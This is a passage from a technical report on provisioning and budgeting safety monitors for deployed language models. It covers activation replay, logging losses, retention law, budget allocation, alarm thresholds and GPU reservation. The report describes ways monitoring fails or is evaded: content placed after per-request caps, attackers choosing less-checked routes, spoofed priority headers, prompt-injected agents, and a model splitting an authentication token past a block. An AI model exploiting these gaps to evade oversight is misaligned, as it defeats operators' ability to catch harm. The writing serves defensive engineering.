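An operator can also save only the tokens and recompute the activations when someone needs them. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The engine can therefore process the saved conversation as one long prompt and recover the activations at every position in a single prefill pass, including positions where the model generated text.

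*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) did this with saved runs of search agents. The researchers passed each run through vLLM once to get the query and key vectors for every token in each hooked layer. From these vectors, they could compute attention at any point where the agent had begun to reason. They used ordinary hooks, since a slow hook matters much less when no user is waiting for an answer.

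In the worked example, Phi-4 has about 14 billion parameters, so one pass takes about 28 billion operations per token. A day's traffic of 432 million tokens would take 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about eight and a half hours to process all of it, or five minutes to process 1%. This estimate leaves out the attention term, which makes long transcripts take more compute.

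Live capture, at about 6% overhead, is better than recomputation for a probe that has to run on every exchange, because recomputing everything would repeat all the arithmetic of serving. For investigations that need the activations of perhaps one conversation in a thousand, saving the tokens and recomputing activations later takes far less compute and storage. The two methods probably break even when somewhat more than 6% of traffic is recomputed, since prefill uses a GPU more efficiently than the original decoding did, and live capture also needs disks for its output.

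Replay requires the exact tokens, because text that looks the same can be split into different tokens. It also requires the same model version and any steering that was active. If an agent's software shortens or summarises old tool results, the final transcript no longer matches the model's input at earlier steps, so the operator has to save the input to each call or a precise record of every edit. Prefix caching must also be off during replay, or the engine will skip the tokens whose activations the investigator wants.

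Cached prefixes also leave gaps in a live recording. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a system for proving that a provider ran the model it claims. The system keeps an additional cache to reconstruct the missing values. *Language Model Security Modules* avoids the problem by reading the prompt only at its last token, which vLLM always computes.

#### Why replay is not exact

Replayed activations usually differ slightly from the originals because computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the representable numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But if the computer adds the two 1s first and then adds 256, it gets 258.

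Serving engines choose different kernels for different batch sizes, and these kernels may add the same numbers in different orders. The engine processed the original token in a batch with other users' requests, and the operator is unlikely to reproduce that batch. Replay also uses prefill kernels for tokens that the engine originally generated with decode kernels. To match every bit, the operator would need the same kernels, batch shapes and GPU type, or kernels that always add in a fixed order.

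The differences stay fairly small because replay uses the saved tokens instead of generating new ones. If the model generated new tokens, one changed token could lead to a completely different answer. A probe score well above the threshold will almost certainly stay above it, but a score of 0.699 could become 0.701 on replay and cross a threshold of 0.7. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny change can also send a token to a different expert, which may cause a larger difference. An operator who relies on replay should therefore log the original score and check that the replayed score matches it within a tolerance.

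Higher precision reduces the rounding differences but slightly lowers throughput. In *FlashProve-Next*, vLLM used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones when it combined partial sums and computed the final output scores. This lowered throughput by 1.2% for a single request, 2.2% for a batch of eight and 2.7% for a batch of 32. The tests used a 0.6-billion-parameter model on a desktop graphics card, so the slowdown could be larger or smaller for a large model on a server.

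Even live recording can change what the model computes. Yu and colleagues compared a small Qwen model's outputs with and without each capture point. Most capture points left the output identical to the last bit, but capturing the query and key vectors in bfloat16 changed it slightly because the capture point split a fused kernel and added a rounding step.

### What an ordinary log contains

Most investigations start with text and actions. A useful log entry for a model call includes the prompt, the output, the time, the exact model version and identifiers for the request and the session. For an agent, the log should record each tool call before it runs and the result afterwards, because a command that crashes the machine would be missing from a log that holds only completed calls.

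The same record should include the monitor's verdict, score and version, and the threshold in force. Without the version, an investigator can't tell whether a low score means the exchange looked harmless or an old probe was still running. The log should also include blocked attempts, such as the one that came before OpenAI's model split the authentication token.

Agents can inflate a log through repetition, because each model call includes the conversation so far. In the earlier example of 200 steps of 1,000 tokens each, a log that stores the complete input and output of every call holds 20.1 million tokens, or about 80 megabytes at four bytes each. Storing only the new tokens and a reference to the previous entry takes 0.8 megabytes, but then one missing entry makes every later context incomplete. Also saving the full conversation at every twentieth step means that a missing entry affects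 only the contexts before the next full save, and raises the total to about 5 megabytes.

These sizes are small compared with those of activations. Srikumar and Nguyen argued that a bank could not practically keep and process a record of everything its agents do. Their argument is probably stronger for processing than for storage, because a day of tokens in the worked example fits on a memory stick, but having a reviewing model read them takes a substantial share of the compute used to serve them.

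### Buffered and durable writes

With a buffered write, the program puts a log entry in memory and continues, and another thread sends it to storage later. With a durable write, the program waits until storage confirms that the entry would survive a crash. Buffered writes are faster, but a crash destroys any entries still in memory, which may include records of the last actions before it.

The right choice between durable and buffered writes depends on how long the logged event takes. If a durable write takes 5 milliseconds, making one before a two-second tool call adds 0.25% to the call's duration. Making one for each output token, when a token takes 7 milliseconds, adds about 70% to generation time. An operator can therefore use durable writes for tool calls and for verdicts that block something, and buffer the text until the end of an answer. Writing many entries together also means waiting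 only once for all of them.

### How common telemetry software discards records

Many operators will want to send these records through the software they already use for performance data. Such software is designed to avoid disrupting the application, even if that means losing records. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for collecting logs, measurements and traces of requests. Its *Logs SDK* specification, which covers the part that runs inside an application, says that accepting a log entry should not block the program. The standard batching setup holds up to 2,048 entries in a queue by default and drops further entries when the queue is full.

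By default, the software can wait up to 30 seconds for a stalled transfer before giving up. If a server writes 200 entries a second, 6,000 new entries arrive in that time, but at most 2,048 fit in the queue. The server therefore loses about 4,000 entries, even though the model keeps answering requests. The specification also requires the software to drop a batch whose transfer has failed, so the exporter, the component that sends the data, must make any retries before it reports a failure.

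The entries often go next to a Collector, a separate program that receives data from many servers and forwards it. OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency* page explains that the Collector also keeps a queue in memory, often with space for 1,000 batches. By default, the Collector retries a failed transfer for up to five minutes, then drops the data. If the queue fills sooner, the Collector drops new arrivals. If a single server sends one batch a second, the five-minute limit comes first. With 20 servers sending at that rate, the queue would fill in 50 seconds unless the Collector merges their batches.

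An operator can make the Collector write its queue to disk before sending, so the data survive a restart. This doesn't protect entries still in the application's memory, and the Collector can still lose data if the disk fills up or the retry limit expires. OpenTelemetry recommends a dedicated message queue such as Kafka for the most critical paths. Kafka can hold entries while the receiving side is down, up to its retention limit, but the operator has to run and pay for another system.

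Log data tends to be lost at busy times. Elastic, whose software stores and searches logs, warns that its agent may fail to export data during high traffic because the outgoing queue fills faster than it drains. The same burst of requests can leave a monitor short of compute and cause the logs of what it missed to be lost. Some versions of the software make these losses hard to notice in time. According to Mintlify's *Log Processors* page, the Rust version counts dropped entries but reports the count at shutdown, which for a busy server could be weeks later.

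The defaults are reasonable for performance data, since losing one measurement in a thousand hardly changes an average, but they are poorly suited to safety logs because the missing entry could be the one that matters. An operator can keep the defaults for measurements and send tool calls and verdicts through a separate, durable queue. Alarms on queue size and dropped entries give some warning, but the operator can confirm that the log is complete only by comparing it with actual traffic. The operator also has to decide, as with a failed monitor, whether the agent may continue when the durable queue is unavailable.

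### How long operators may keep records, and how long they must

Some customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider agrees not to store prompts and outputs after answering the request. These contracts usually make exceptions for legal duties or suspected abuse, though the exceptions vary. Classifiers and probes can still check the exchange while it is in memory. The provider may also be able to keep a score or verdict, depending on the contract's wording, but it can't replay the conversation. The contract would probably also bar saving activations, since the model computes them from the customer's text and they can reveal much of it.

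An asynchronous reviewer that falls behind can ordinarily catch up overnight from the logs, but not if a contract requires the provider to delete the text immediately. The provider must then review every exchange before deleting it, accept that some will go unreviewed, or leave the review to the customer, who can keep its own log.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sets a minimum retention period for systems it classes as high-risk, including those for recruitment, education and access to essential services. A general chatbot or coding agent isn't automatically high-risk, but a company that builds a recruitment tool on the same model may be the provider of a high-risk system.

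According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and follow how the system operates. The Act specifies what logs must contain, such as the start and end of each use, only for certain biometric identification systems. It doesn't require systems to record activations. In the worked example, six months of hidden states would take up 32,000 terabytes, while the tokens from the same period would fit on a laptop.

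Article 19, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The article mentions data protection law in particular, so providers can't use the six-month minimum as a general excuse for keeping personal data. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system in their work. Both requirements apply only to logs under the organisation's control.

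None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law postponed them. That law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems in the fields listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education, now have until 2 December 2027. Systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates have until 2 August 2028. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* page gives the same two dates for the duty to keep logs. A grace period covers some systems already on the market before those dates.

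A zero-data-retention contract can leave a deployer with more logging to do than it expects. If a company screens job applicants with a tool whose supplier stores nothing, the supplier may have no logs to provide after a complaint. The company would have to log the events itself and keep the logs for six months, and they could have gaps if a queue drops entries when it is full.

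## Setting the size of the budget and dividing it

Probes, classifiers, reviewing models and logs are all paid for from the same budget, so an operator has to decide how much to spend in total and which traffic should get the most thorough checks. Other companies' published figures are a poor guide to the total because they are percentages of different quantities.

### Choosing a unit and a denominator

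A classifier that uses 1 unit of compute per exchange adds 20% overhead to a model that uses 5 units and 4% to a model that uses 25, although it does the same work and catches the same attacks in both cases. Overhead percentages for different models therefore can't show which company checks its traffic more thoroughly.

Anthropic's figure of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0, for example, would rise to about 5% for a model that needed a fifth of the compute per exchange. The 3.5 in Cunningham and colleagues' table is relative to an older set of classifiers, so reading it as a percentage of the model's own compute would overestimate the overhead about fourfold. OpenAI's average of about 20% would be only 10% of its total compute if the inference it monitors were half of that total.

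A fixed percentage also ties the monitoring budget to the amount of compute the model uses. Suppose an operator with a 4% budget replaces a model that uses 25 units of compute per exchange with an equally capable one that uses 5. The allowance for checks falls from 1 unit per exchange to 0.2, which is too little to run the classifier, even though attackers can do as much harm as before. A budget set in absolute terms, such as GPU-seconds per thousand exchanges, doesn't shrink when the model becomes more efficient. Unlike operation counts, GPU-seconds also reflect the difference between reading and writing tokens.

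### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | Example | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of compute | 4% of serving compute over a month | Which requests the monitor checks, and when |
| Cap per request | At most 20,000 tokens read | Total spending, and anything after the cap |
| Latency allowance | At most 200 milliseconds before the first token | Compute, and the quality of the check |
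| Peak capacity | 40 GPUs for monitors | Which checks to drop when all 40 are busy |

An operator can meet a monthly average while checking very little on busy afternoons. A cap per request prevents one enormous transcript from using up the budget, but an attacker who guesses the cap can put the harmful part after it. Total monitoring compute still grows with the number of requests, and an agent that splits its task into 200 requests gets a separate cap for each one.

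A latency allowance protects users from long waits. The operator can stay within it by adding GPUs, switching to a weaker monitor or making the check asynchronous, so it is a poor measure of either cost or safety.

Peak capacity determines how much hardware the operator needs, and demand for monitoring can rise faster than traffic. At 100 exchanges a second and an escalation rate of 5.5%, the second stage of a cascade handles 5.5 exchanges a second. If traffic triples and the escalation rate doubles during an attack, that stage has to handle 33 a second. Hardware sized for the average could handle only a sixth of that load. An operator will probably need all four limits. The average determines the bill, and the others determine what happens to individual requests.

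### Spending where the next unit prevents the most harm

Once the operator has fixed the total, it can divide traffic into classes and choose how much to spend on each. For class i, let n_i be the number of exchanges, h_i the expected harm per exchange (the rate of harmful cases times their severity) and x_i the monitoring compute per exchange. D_i(x_i) is the probability that this much checking stops the harm. The operator wants to

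maximise Σ n_i · h_i · D_i(x_i), subject to Σ n_i · x_i ≤ B

where B is the total budget. If extra compute brings diminishing returns, the best allocation satisfies

h_i · D_i′(x_i) = λ

for every class that receives any compute. D_i′ is the gain in detection from slightly more compute, and λ is the same number for all these classes. If one more unit prevented more harm in chats than in agent sessions, the operator could move a unit from sessions to chats and prevent more harm at no extra cost. A class gets nothing if even its first unit would prevent less than λ.

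As an example, imagine an operator with 1,000 units to spend on 900 chats and 100 agent sessions. Each chat has an expected harm of 1, and each session 20. Chats are short and easy to judge, so their detection curve is 1 − e^(−4x). Sessions need much more reading, and theirs is 1 − e^(−x/2). With a units per chat and b per session, the best allocation solves

4e^(−4a) = 10e^(−b/2) and 900a + 100b = 1,000

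which gives a = 0.48 and b = 5.68.

| Allocation | Units per chat | Units per session | Harmful chats stopped | Harmful sessions stopped | Total harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everything | 1 | 1 | 98% | 39% | 58% |
| Everything on sessions | 0 | 10 | 0% | 99% | 69% |
| Equal marginal benefit | 0.48 | 5.68 | 85% | 94% | 91% |

Sessions account for 69% of the expected harm but get 57% of the compute, because the first half-unit used on a chat is so effective.

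Real monitors come in fixed sizes, so ranking them by benefit per unit of compute doesn't always give the best selection. With 10 units left, a check that uses 6 and prevents 66 units of harm ranks above two checks that each use 5 and prevent 50. But the two together fit the budget and prevent 100. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, point out that this ranking is only a heuristic, and that exact selection is a knapsack problem (choosing items of fixed size to fill a limited space). The heuristic works well when each check is small compared with the budget.

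D_i has to measure harm stopped, which is often less than harm noticed. A reviewing model that recognises every deleted database an hour later has excellent detection and prevents almost nothing. Park and colleagues study a similar problem, in which people have time to review only some of a language model's answers. They score each answer by

risk · fixability · impact / cost

and compare this with ranking by risk alone. Their benchmark has 720 answers, half of them wrong, and allows 144 reviews. Both rankings put almost the same number of wrong answers in front of reviewers. But the available evidence was enough to repair about 102 of the wrong answers picked by the full score, compared with 43 of those picked by risk alone.

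The full score also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because many of them were hard to repair. In one run, reviewers saw none of the answers that overstated the scope of a claim. An operator that used such a score for monitoring could likewise ignore the worst harms because its tools are bad at stopping them. The benchmark assigns fixability by type of error, so the result shows that the ranking helps when those estimates are roughly right, but not that an operator could estimate fixability that accurately.

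### Choosing which alerts to act on

An operator also has to ration what happens after a check, since it can refuse, pause or send to human review only so many exchanges. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933, gives the best rule when the operator has a limit on false alarms. For each pattern of monitor results, calculate the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(results | harmful) / P(results | harmless)

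The system then acts on the patterns with the highest ratios first, until it reaches the limit. If acting on every case with the last pattern would exceed the limit, it acts on a random subset of those cases. No other rule that uses the same results catches more harmful cases with the same number of false alarms.

Here is an invented example with a probe and a classifier.

| Which monitors flag the exchange | Share of harmful exchanges | Share of harmless exchanges | Likelihood ratio |
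|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 0.1% | 400 |
| Classifier only | 20% | 0.4% | 50 |
| Probe only | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| Neither | 10% | 94.5% | 0.1 |

If the operator can tolerate false alarms on 0.5% of harmless exchanges, it should act on the first two rows, which catches 60% of the harmful ones. Acting on the third row (the probe-only cases) instead of the second would reduce the total caught to about 42%, even though the third row contains more harmful exchanges. After the first row, the limit leaves room for only 0.4 percentage points of false alarms, enough to act on 8% of the probe-only cases.

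To compare classes of traffic, the operator also has to multiply the ratio by how common harm is in each class. A ratio of 50 in a class where 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful means that about 1 alert in 200 is real, while a ratio of only 6 in a class where 1 in 100 is harmful means that about 1 alert in 18 is real. If the harms differ in severity, the operator can multiply by severity too. Hua and colleagues (2025), whose work Cunningham and colleagues cite, study how best to combine several monitors under a limit on cost.

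The lemma assumes that the operator knows how often each result occurs, but the operator has to estimate this from examples. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that this can go badly wrong. Gao tested probes on an agent whose tools returned text with hidden malicious instructions. One probe ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones about 92% of the time, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20%. A good ranking therefore didn't guarantee a usable alarm, although the test was small and its 38 cases fell just short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance.

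A false-alarm limit also needs a unit, such as steps or tasks. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps will flag about 40% of harmless ten-step tasks if its errors are independent. If each alarm pauses the task, users experience the per-task rate.

Keeping the false alarm rate low also takes a lot of data. By Gao's formula, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold that keeps false alarms below 5% with 95% confidence. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. Ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten independent cases. The threshold keeps false alarms under the limit only while new traffic resembles the old, and it may be too high to catch many harmful cases.

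### False alarms, reviewers and waiting time

Gao's fuller objective is the benefit of catching harm minus the costs of false alarms and of running the monitor. Gao doesn't estimate these costs, but rough estimates show why the budget should include them.

An operator that serves 10 million exchanges a day at one cent each spends $100,000 a day on serving. Monitoring with a 1% overhead adds $1,000. If the monitor flags 0.05% of exchanges and each takes a person five minutes to review, the operator needs about 417 hours of review a day. At $60 an hour, that review costs about $25,000, 25 times as much as the monitoring compute. The operator could therefore save far more by halving false alarms than by eliminating the monitor's compute cost. At five minutes each, the roughly seven alerts a day from OpenAI's internal coding agents would take about 35 minutes to review.

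Refusals without human review also have a cost. In Cunningham and colleagues' table, the production system uses much less compute than the earlier two-stage cascade but refuses 0.050% of traffic instead of 0.036%. If the table's baseline corresponds to an overhead of 23.7%, switching to the production system would save this operator about $5,800 a day and refuse about 1,400 more exchanges. Assuming all the additional refusals are mistakes and protection stays the same, switching would be worthwhile only if a mistaken refusal costs less than about $4. The two refusal rates may not come from the same traffic, so the $4 figure is rough.

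Added latency affects every harmless user. A delay of 100 milliseconds on each of the 10 million exchanges adds up to 278 hours of waiting a day. Most people wouldn't notice the delay in a single chat, but an agent that makes 200 calls in a row would take 20 seconds longer.

An average false-alarm rate can also hide differences between groups of users. A rate of 0.5% could mean no false alarms for nine-tenths of users and a 5% rate for the rest, who might be security researchers or biologists. Gao suggests that an operator may need a separate limit for each group, but each limit then needs its own calibration data.

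### When the risk estimates are wrong

The rate and severity of harm are the least certain inputs to the allocation formula. If an operator inspects 100,000 random chats and finds no serious case, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. At 10 million chats a day, that would be 300 serious cases. Severity is even harder to estimate for a harm that has never resulted from a chat, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

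The estimates can also reinforce themselves, because an operator who thinks chats are safe checks them lightly, finds few problems and takes this as confirmation.

Moderate errors in estimating harm have a fairly small effect. If the operator in the earlier example underestimates the harm from chats tenfold, it allocates 0.21 units to each chat instead of 0.48, and the share of total harm prevented falls from 91% to 85%. But if it underestimates the harm a hundredfold, the formula allocates no monitoring to chats, and the share falls to 69%.

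Attackers make this worse because they can respond to the allocation. When the operator divides the budget so that the marginal benefit is equal for chats and sessions, it stops 85% of harmful chats and 94% of harmful sessions. Attackers who can do the same damage through either route will choose chats. If the operator spends everything on sessions, attackers can avoid its monitors completely by using chats.

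Against such attackers, the operator should make detection equally likely on both routes. In the example, this means spending 0.59 units on each chat and 4.71 on each session, which stops about 90.5% on either route. If the attackers don't switch routes, this split prevents only about one percentage point less of the total harm than the original optimum. The operator needs to do this only for harms that attackers can cause through either route. An attacker can get dangerous instructions from a chat or an agent, but can't delete a company's database through a chat without tools. The detection curves may also change, since attackers learn how to fool a particular monitor.

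### A minimum for all traffic

A simpler protection is to give every exchange a minimum check and optimise only the remaining budget. For the operator who underestimated chats a hundredfold, a minimum of 0.25 units per chat would take 225 of its 1,000 units and stop 63% of harmful chats.

| | Harm prevented without a minimum | Harm prevented with a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's low estimate is right | 98.9% | 97.8% |
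| Chats are 100 times as harmful as it thinks | 69% | 87% |

Setting a minimum loses about one percentage point if the estimate is right and recovers 18 or 19 if it is badly wrong. This makes a minimum attractive, but the result depends on having a check that is fairly good and needs little compute. A probe on all traffic comes close to this. Running a reviewing model on every chat could use up the budget before the operator reaches its riskiest sessions.

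If every exchange gets the same light check, attackers can practise against it until they get through. The operator can make the checks less predictable by also sending the second stage a random 1% of the exchanges that the probe clears. At an escalation rate of 5.5%, this would increase second-stage compute by about 17%. It would also give the operator a random sample of what the probe misses, which helps correct the risk estimates.

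The operator has to decide what the minimum measures. A minimum share of compute favours inefficient monitoring. If a rule had required 5%, Anthropic's first classifiers would have met it, but the newer system, at about 1%, would not, even though it found attacks at least as well in tests. A minimum coverage rate avoids this problem, but an operator could meet it with a check that catches almost nothing. A more useful minimum would require both a coverage rate and a detection rate on planted attacks.

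### Minimums in law and in safety frameworks

The EU's main guidance leaves the size of the budget to the developer and lists monitoring of inputs and outputs only as an example of a suitable safeguard. This guidance is a code of practice that gives developers of general-purpose AI models a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act (European Commission, 2025). Developers who sign its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, the same two quantities that the allocation formula needs. The estimate can be as rough as "moderate" or as specific as a percentage range and a sum in euros. Signatories also have to allow a safety margin, for example for the chance that someone gets around a safeguard or switches it off.

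Under Measure 8.2, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, a company's management bodies oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. The resources must be "appropriate" for the risks, but the measure gives no figure. The measures on safeguards and on monitoring after release don't set a minimum level of spending or coverage either. A spending minimum would fit awkwardly with the rest of the code, which gives credit to developers who achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

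Developers' own commitments seem similarly general. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes commitments to safeguards that would significantly reduce the risk of serious misuse. A company could keep these commitments with any amount of compute that achieves this reduction. When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, it described the additional compute only as "moderate".

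The closest thing to a public figure for monitoring coverage is for OpenAI's internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, less than 0.1% of their traffic is outside the company's monitoring, mostly in custom or local setups. This figure describes OpenAI's current practice and doesn't commit the company to a minimum.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as recent or pending state laws that a leading AI developer wants to turn into federal law. These laws and developers' frameworks set no known minimum for monitoring compute or coverage. The evidence for the state laws is weaker than for the EU code because it comes from a policy summary, which could easily omit a technical requirement in a statute.

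## Guaranteeing capacity for monitors under load

A monitoring budget that is ample on average can still run out for a few minutes. Suppose a system serves 10,000 exchanges a second, and a probe sends 550 of them to a second-stage classifier. That is 5.5%, the rate Anthropic measured on its own traffic. The operator runs 79 classifier servers that can each handle 10 exchanges a second, or 790 in total, so the servers are busy about 70% of the time.

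Then the escalation rate triples to 1,650 exchanges a second for one minute, perhaps because of an automated attack. The backlog grows by 860 exchanges a second until 51,600 are waiting. When the rate returns to normal, the servers have spare capacity for only 240 exchanges a second, so they need about 215 seconds to catch up. At the peak of the backlog, a new exchange waits 65 seconds for its check to start. The average load over the hour rises only from 69.6% to 71.9%, which an operator would hardly notice.

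The number of servers needed depends on how long a check may wait. If exchanges arrive at rate A for T seconds, the queue starts empty and no check may wait longer than L seconds, the second stage needs a capacity of at least

C = A · T / (T + L)

| Longest wait allowed | Servers for a one-minute surge | Servers for a ten-minute surge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165 | 165 |
| 10 seconds | 142 | 163 |
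| 60 seconds | 83 | 150 |

Allowing a delay saves a lot of hardware in a short surge but very little in a long one. The figures are slightly optimistic, because real checks arrive in clumps and some wait even at 70% load. Only the second stage needs reserved capacity, since the probe runs inside the model's forward pass. With 142 servers, the second stage would be busy only 39% of the time in normal traffic.

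### Separate machines and partitioned GPUs

A separate pool of machines gives monitors the strongest guarantee of capacity, because user traffic can't use their processors. But teams size dedicated pools for peak demand and keep paying for the unused capacity when traffic falls (Red Hat Developer, 2026). An operator can use the idle machines for interruptible work, such as running a new probe on old logs.

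A small monitor may not need a whole GPU. NVIDIA's *Concepts* compares three ways to share one. CUDA streams are separate queues of work within one program, the Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs share a GPU, and Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware.

| | CUDA streams | MPS | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of partitions | Unlimited | 48 | 7 |
| Control over processor share | None | Limit by percentage | Fixed partition |
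| Guaranteed memory bandwidth | No | No | Yes |
| When the operator can change the division | Any time | When a program starts | When the GPU is idle |

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a reviewing model can write out its reasoning. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) gives each partition its own path through the memory system. According to NVIDIA (2025), a program in one partition therefore runs at a predictable speed even if a program in another partition saturates its own memory.

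MIG's slices are coarse. Each has about a seventh of the GPU's processors and an eighth of its memory. On an A100 with 80 gigabytes, the smallest partition has 10 gigabytes. A 4-billion-parameter classifier takes up 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which leaves a little space for its cache. Seven such partitions leave an eighth of the GPU's memory unused.

Reserving one slice for a monitor also takes much more than one slice from the main model. The A100 has no partition size between four slices and the full seven, so the largest partition left for the model has four-sevenths of the processors and half the memory. MIG also prevents direct transfers between GPUs, which large models usually need because they run on several GPUs. It is therefore better for dividing a GPU among several monitors than for running a monitor on the same GPU as a large model.

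NVIDIA offers MIG on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. From version 1.36, Kubernetes, a widely used system for assigning programs to machines, can by default allocate partitions created on demand, according to Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)*. This helps with planned changes, but an operator can't enlarge a monitor's partition during a surge while its GPU is busy.

MPS has a newer mode that gives each program exclusive processors. NVIDIA's *Common Tasks* explains that other programs can't use these processors even when they are idle. From driver version r610, the mode also keeps some faults from spreading, so a crash in one program is less likely to stop the others. The mode doesn't reserve memory bandwidth.

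### Reserved memory

Version 3 of MPS can also reserve GPU memory. NVIDIA's *MPS v3 Memory Partitioning* describes a soft limit and a hard limit for each group of programs. Memory up to the soft limit is guaranteed. Between the two limits, a program borrows memory that others aren't using, and any request beyond the hard limit fails.

MPS enforces the guarantee by terminating borrowers. If a monitor below its soft limit runs out of memory, MPS shuts down a program above its own soft limit and lets the monitor try again. Little memory sits idle, but the operator has to choose the borrowers carefully. If the serving engine had borrowed the monitor's memory, terminating it would end every conversation on that GPU. By contrast, ORIGAMI's method of returning a monitor's memory to the KV cache interrupts only a few requests. Under MPS, an offline batch job that can restart is a safer borrower than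 the serving engine.

The monitor's soft limit has to cover its peak use, or MPS could terminate the monitor itself during a surge. The feature requires Linux and CUDA 13.4 or newer, and doesn't work with MIG. A limit set on Docker's parent group may not reach the container, so the operator should set the limit on the container's own group and read it back.

### Priority scheduling

With priority scheduling, monitors and users share the same servers instead of having fixed partitions, and the monitors' requests go first when requests have to wait. However, priority does not reserve capacity, according to *Priority Scheduling* in the documentation for NVIDIA's Dynamo serving framework. Dynamo's strict priority reorders only the requests waiting in one queue. It doesn't interrupt requests that are already running, and a new request can sometimes start immediately while others wait.

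The operator also has to turn on priority in both the router that distributes requests and the engine that runs them. vLLM and SGLang each need a start-up setting, while Dynamo can't yet pass priorities to TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's engine. vLLM serves requests with smaller priority values first, whereas Dynamo treats larger values as more important and converts them for vLLM. An operator who converts them again by hand would put monitors last, and wouldn't see the effect until requests started to queue.

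llm-d, open-source software that distributes requests among copies of a model, comes closer to a reservation. As llm-d's *Flow Control* explains, it holds waiting requests in a central queue and sorts them into priority bands, which it serves in strict order. Each band can have its own ceiling, a level of saturation at which its requests stop going to the servers. llm-d calculates saturation by taking the larger of queue pressure and KV cache pressure on each server and averaging over the servers.

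If ordinary traffic has a ceiling of 80% and monitors have one of 100%, roughly the last fifth of the pool stays free for monitors. Priority without lower ceilings is much weaker, because llm-d stops sending requests from all bands at full saturation, as Red Hat's *Managing mixed workloads with priority queuing* explains. The lower ceiling makes users queue while some capacity is still free. Batch jobs ranked below users can't use that capacity, because llm-d also holds back every band below one that has reached its ceiling. If batch jobs are already running when more important requests are waiting, llm-d can terminate them to make room, provided the operator has enabled this and given the jobs a negative priority. The capacity returns only after the engine has freed the terminated job's memory, and the job loses its work.

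Queue limits need as much attention as priorities. llm-d's example configuration allows 500 waiting requests in the top band and discards any that have waited for 60 seconds. In the surge described earlier, the backlog would pass 500 in about 0.6 seconds. The queue would then reject 860 of the 1,650 checks arriving each second, despite their top priority.

Clients can specify the priority in a request header, so llm-d advises operators to remove these headers from outside traffic and set them on a trusted gateway. Otherwise, attackers could label their own requests as monitoring and use up the capacity reserved for it.

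Flow control orders requests for a shared pool of servers, so it helps a reviewing model that runs on the same pool as the users' model. It can't protect a classifier that runs on separate servers when those are overloaded. Red Hat now supports flow control as a standard feature of AI Inference 3.5, but in llm-d's own version, operators still have to enable it.

### Priority inversion

Priority inversion occurs when important work waits for less important work. It can happen even after a router has ordered requests correctly, because model servers typically arrange their batches by arrival time or length. On a server that processes 20,000 tokens a second, for example, even a high-priority safety check could wait five seconds behind a batch job's unchunked 100,000-token prompt. llm-d addresses this by keeping only a small buffer of requests on each server, so that most of the waiting happens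 in the central queue.

Giving an in-line check the wrong priority causes another inversion. If a user's answer has high priority but the check that must approve it counts as background work, then under load the check waits behind other users' requests and delays the answer. On shared GPUs, the two can block each other permanently, because answers waiting for approval stay in the KV cache, and if they fill it, the checks can't start. The check therefore has to inherit the priority of the answer that depends on it, and it needs memory reserved for it.

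#### Why overload rules drop background checks

Google's *Handling Overload*, a guide to running large online services, divides requests into four levels of criticality.

| Level | Typical use | Expected availability |
|---|---|---|
| CRITICAL_PLUS | Requests whose failure would seriously affect users | Capacity for all expected traffic |
| CRITICAL | Default for production systems | Capacity for all expected traffic |
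| SHEDDABLE_PLUS | Default for batch jobs, which can retry later | Sometimes partly unavailable |
| SHEDDABLE | Least critical traffic | Often partly, and occasionally fully, unavailable |

Under overload, Google's servers reject requests at the lower criticality levels first. This works well for services such as Gmail, where the main concern is failures users can see, but users don't notice when nobody checks a conversation. If an operator runs its asynchronous reviewer as a batch job, the reviewer's requests default to SHEDDABLE_PLUS, so the system drops them before any ordinary request. The label also affects purchasing, because Google expects teams to provide enough capacity only for the top two levels.

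Google's systems pass a request's criticality level on to any further requests it triggers. This protects an in-line check on a user's chat but not a check on an overnight coding agent, whose traffic counts as a batch job even though nobody may be watching what it does.

An operator can avoid this by setting a check's criticality level explicitly. Google treats criticality separately from speed. Search suggestions, for example, have to appear quickly, but the system can drop them without much harm. An asynchronous review can wait a little but must eventually run, so it should have high criticality and a relatively loose deadline.

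### Fair shares and quotas per customer

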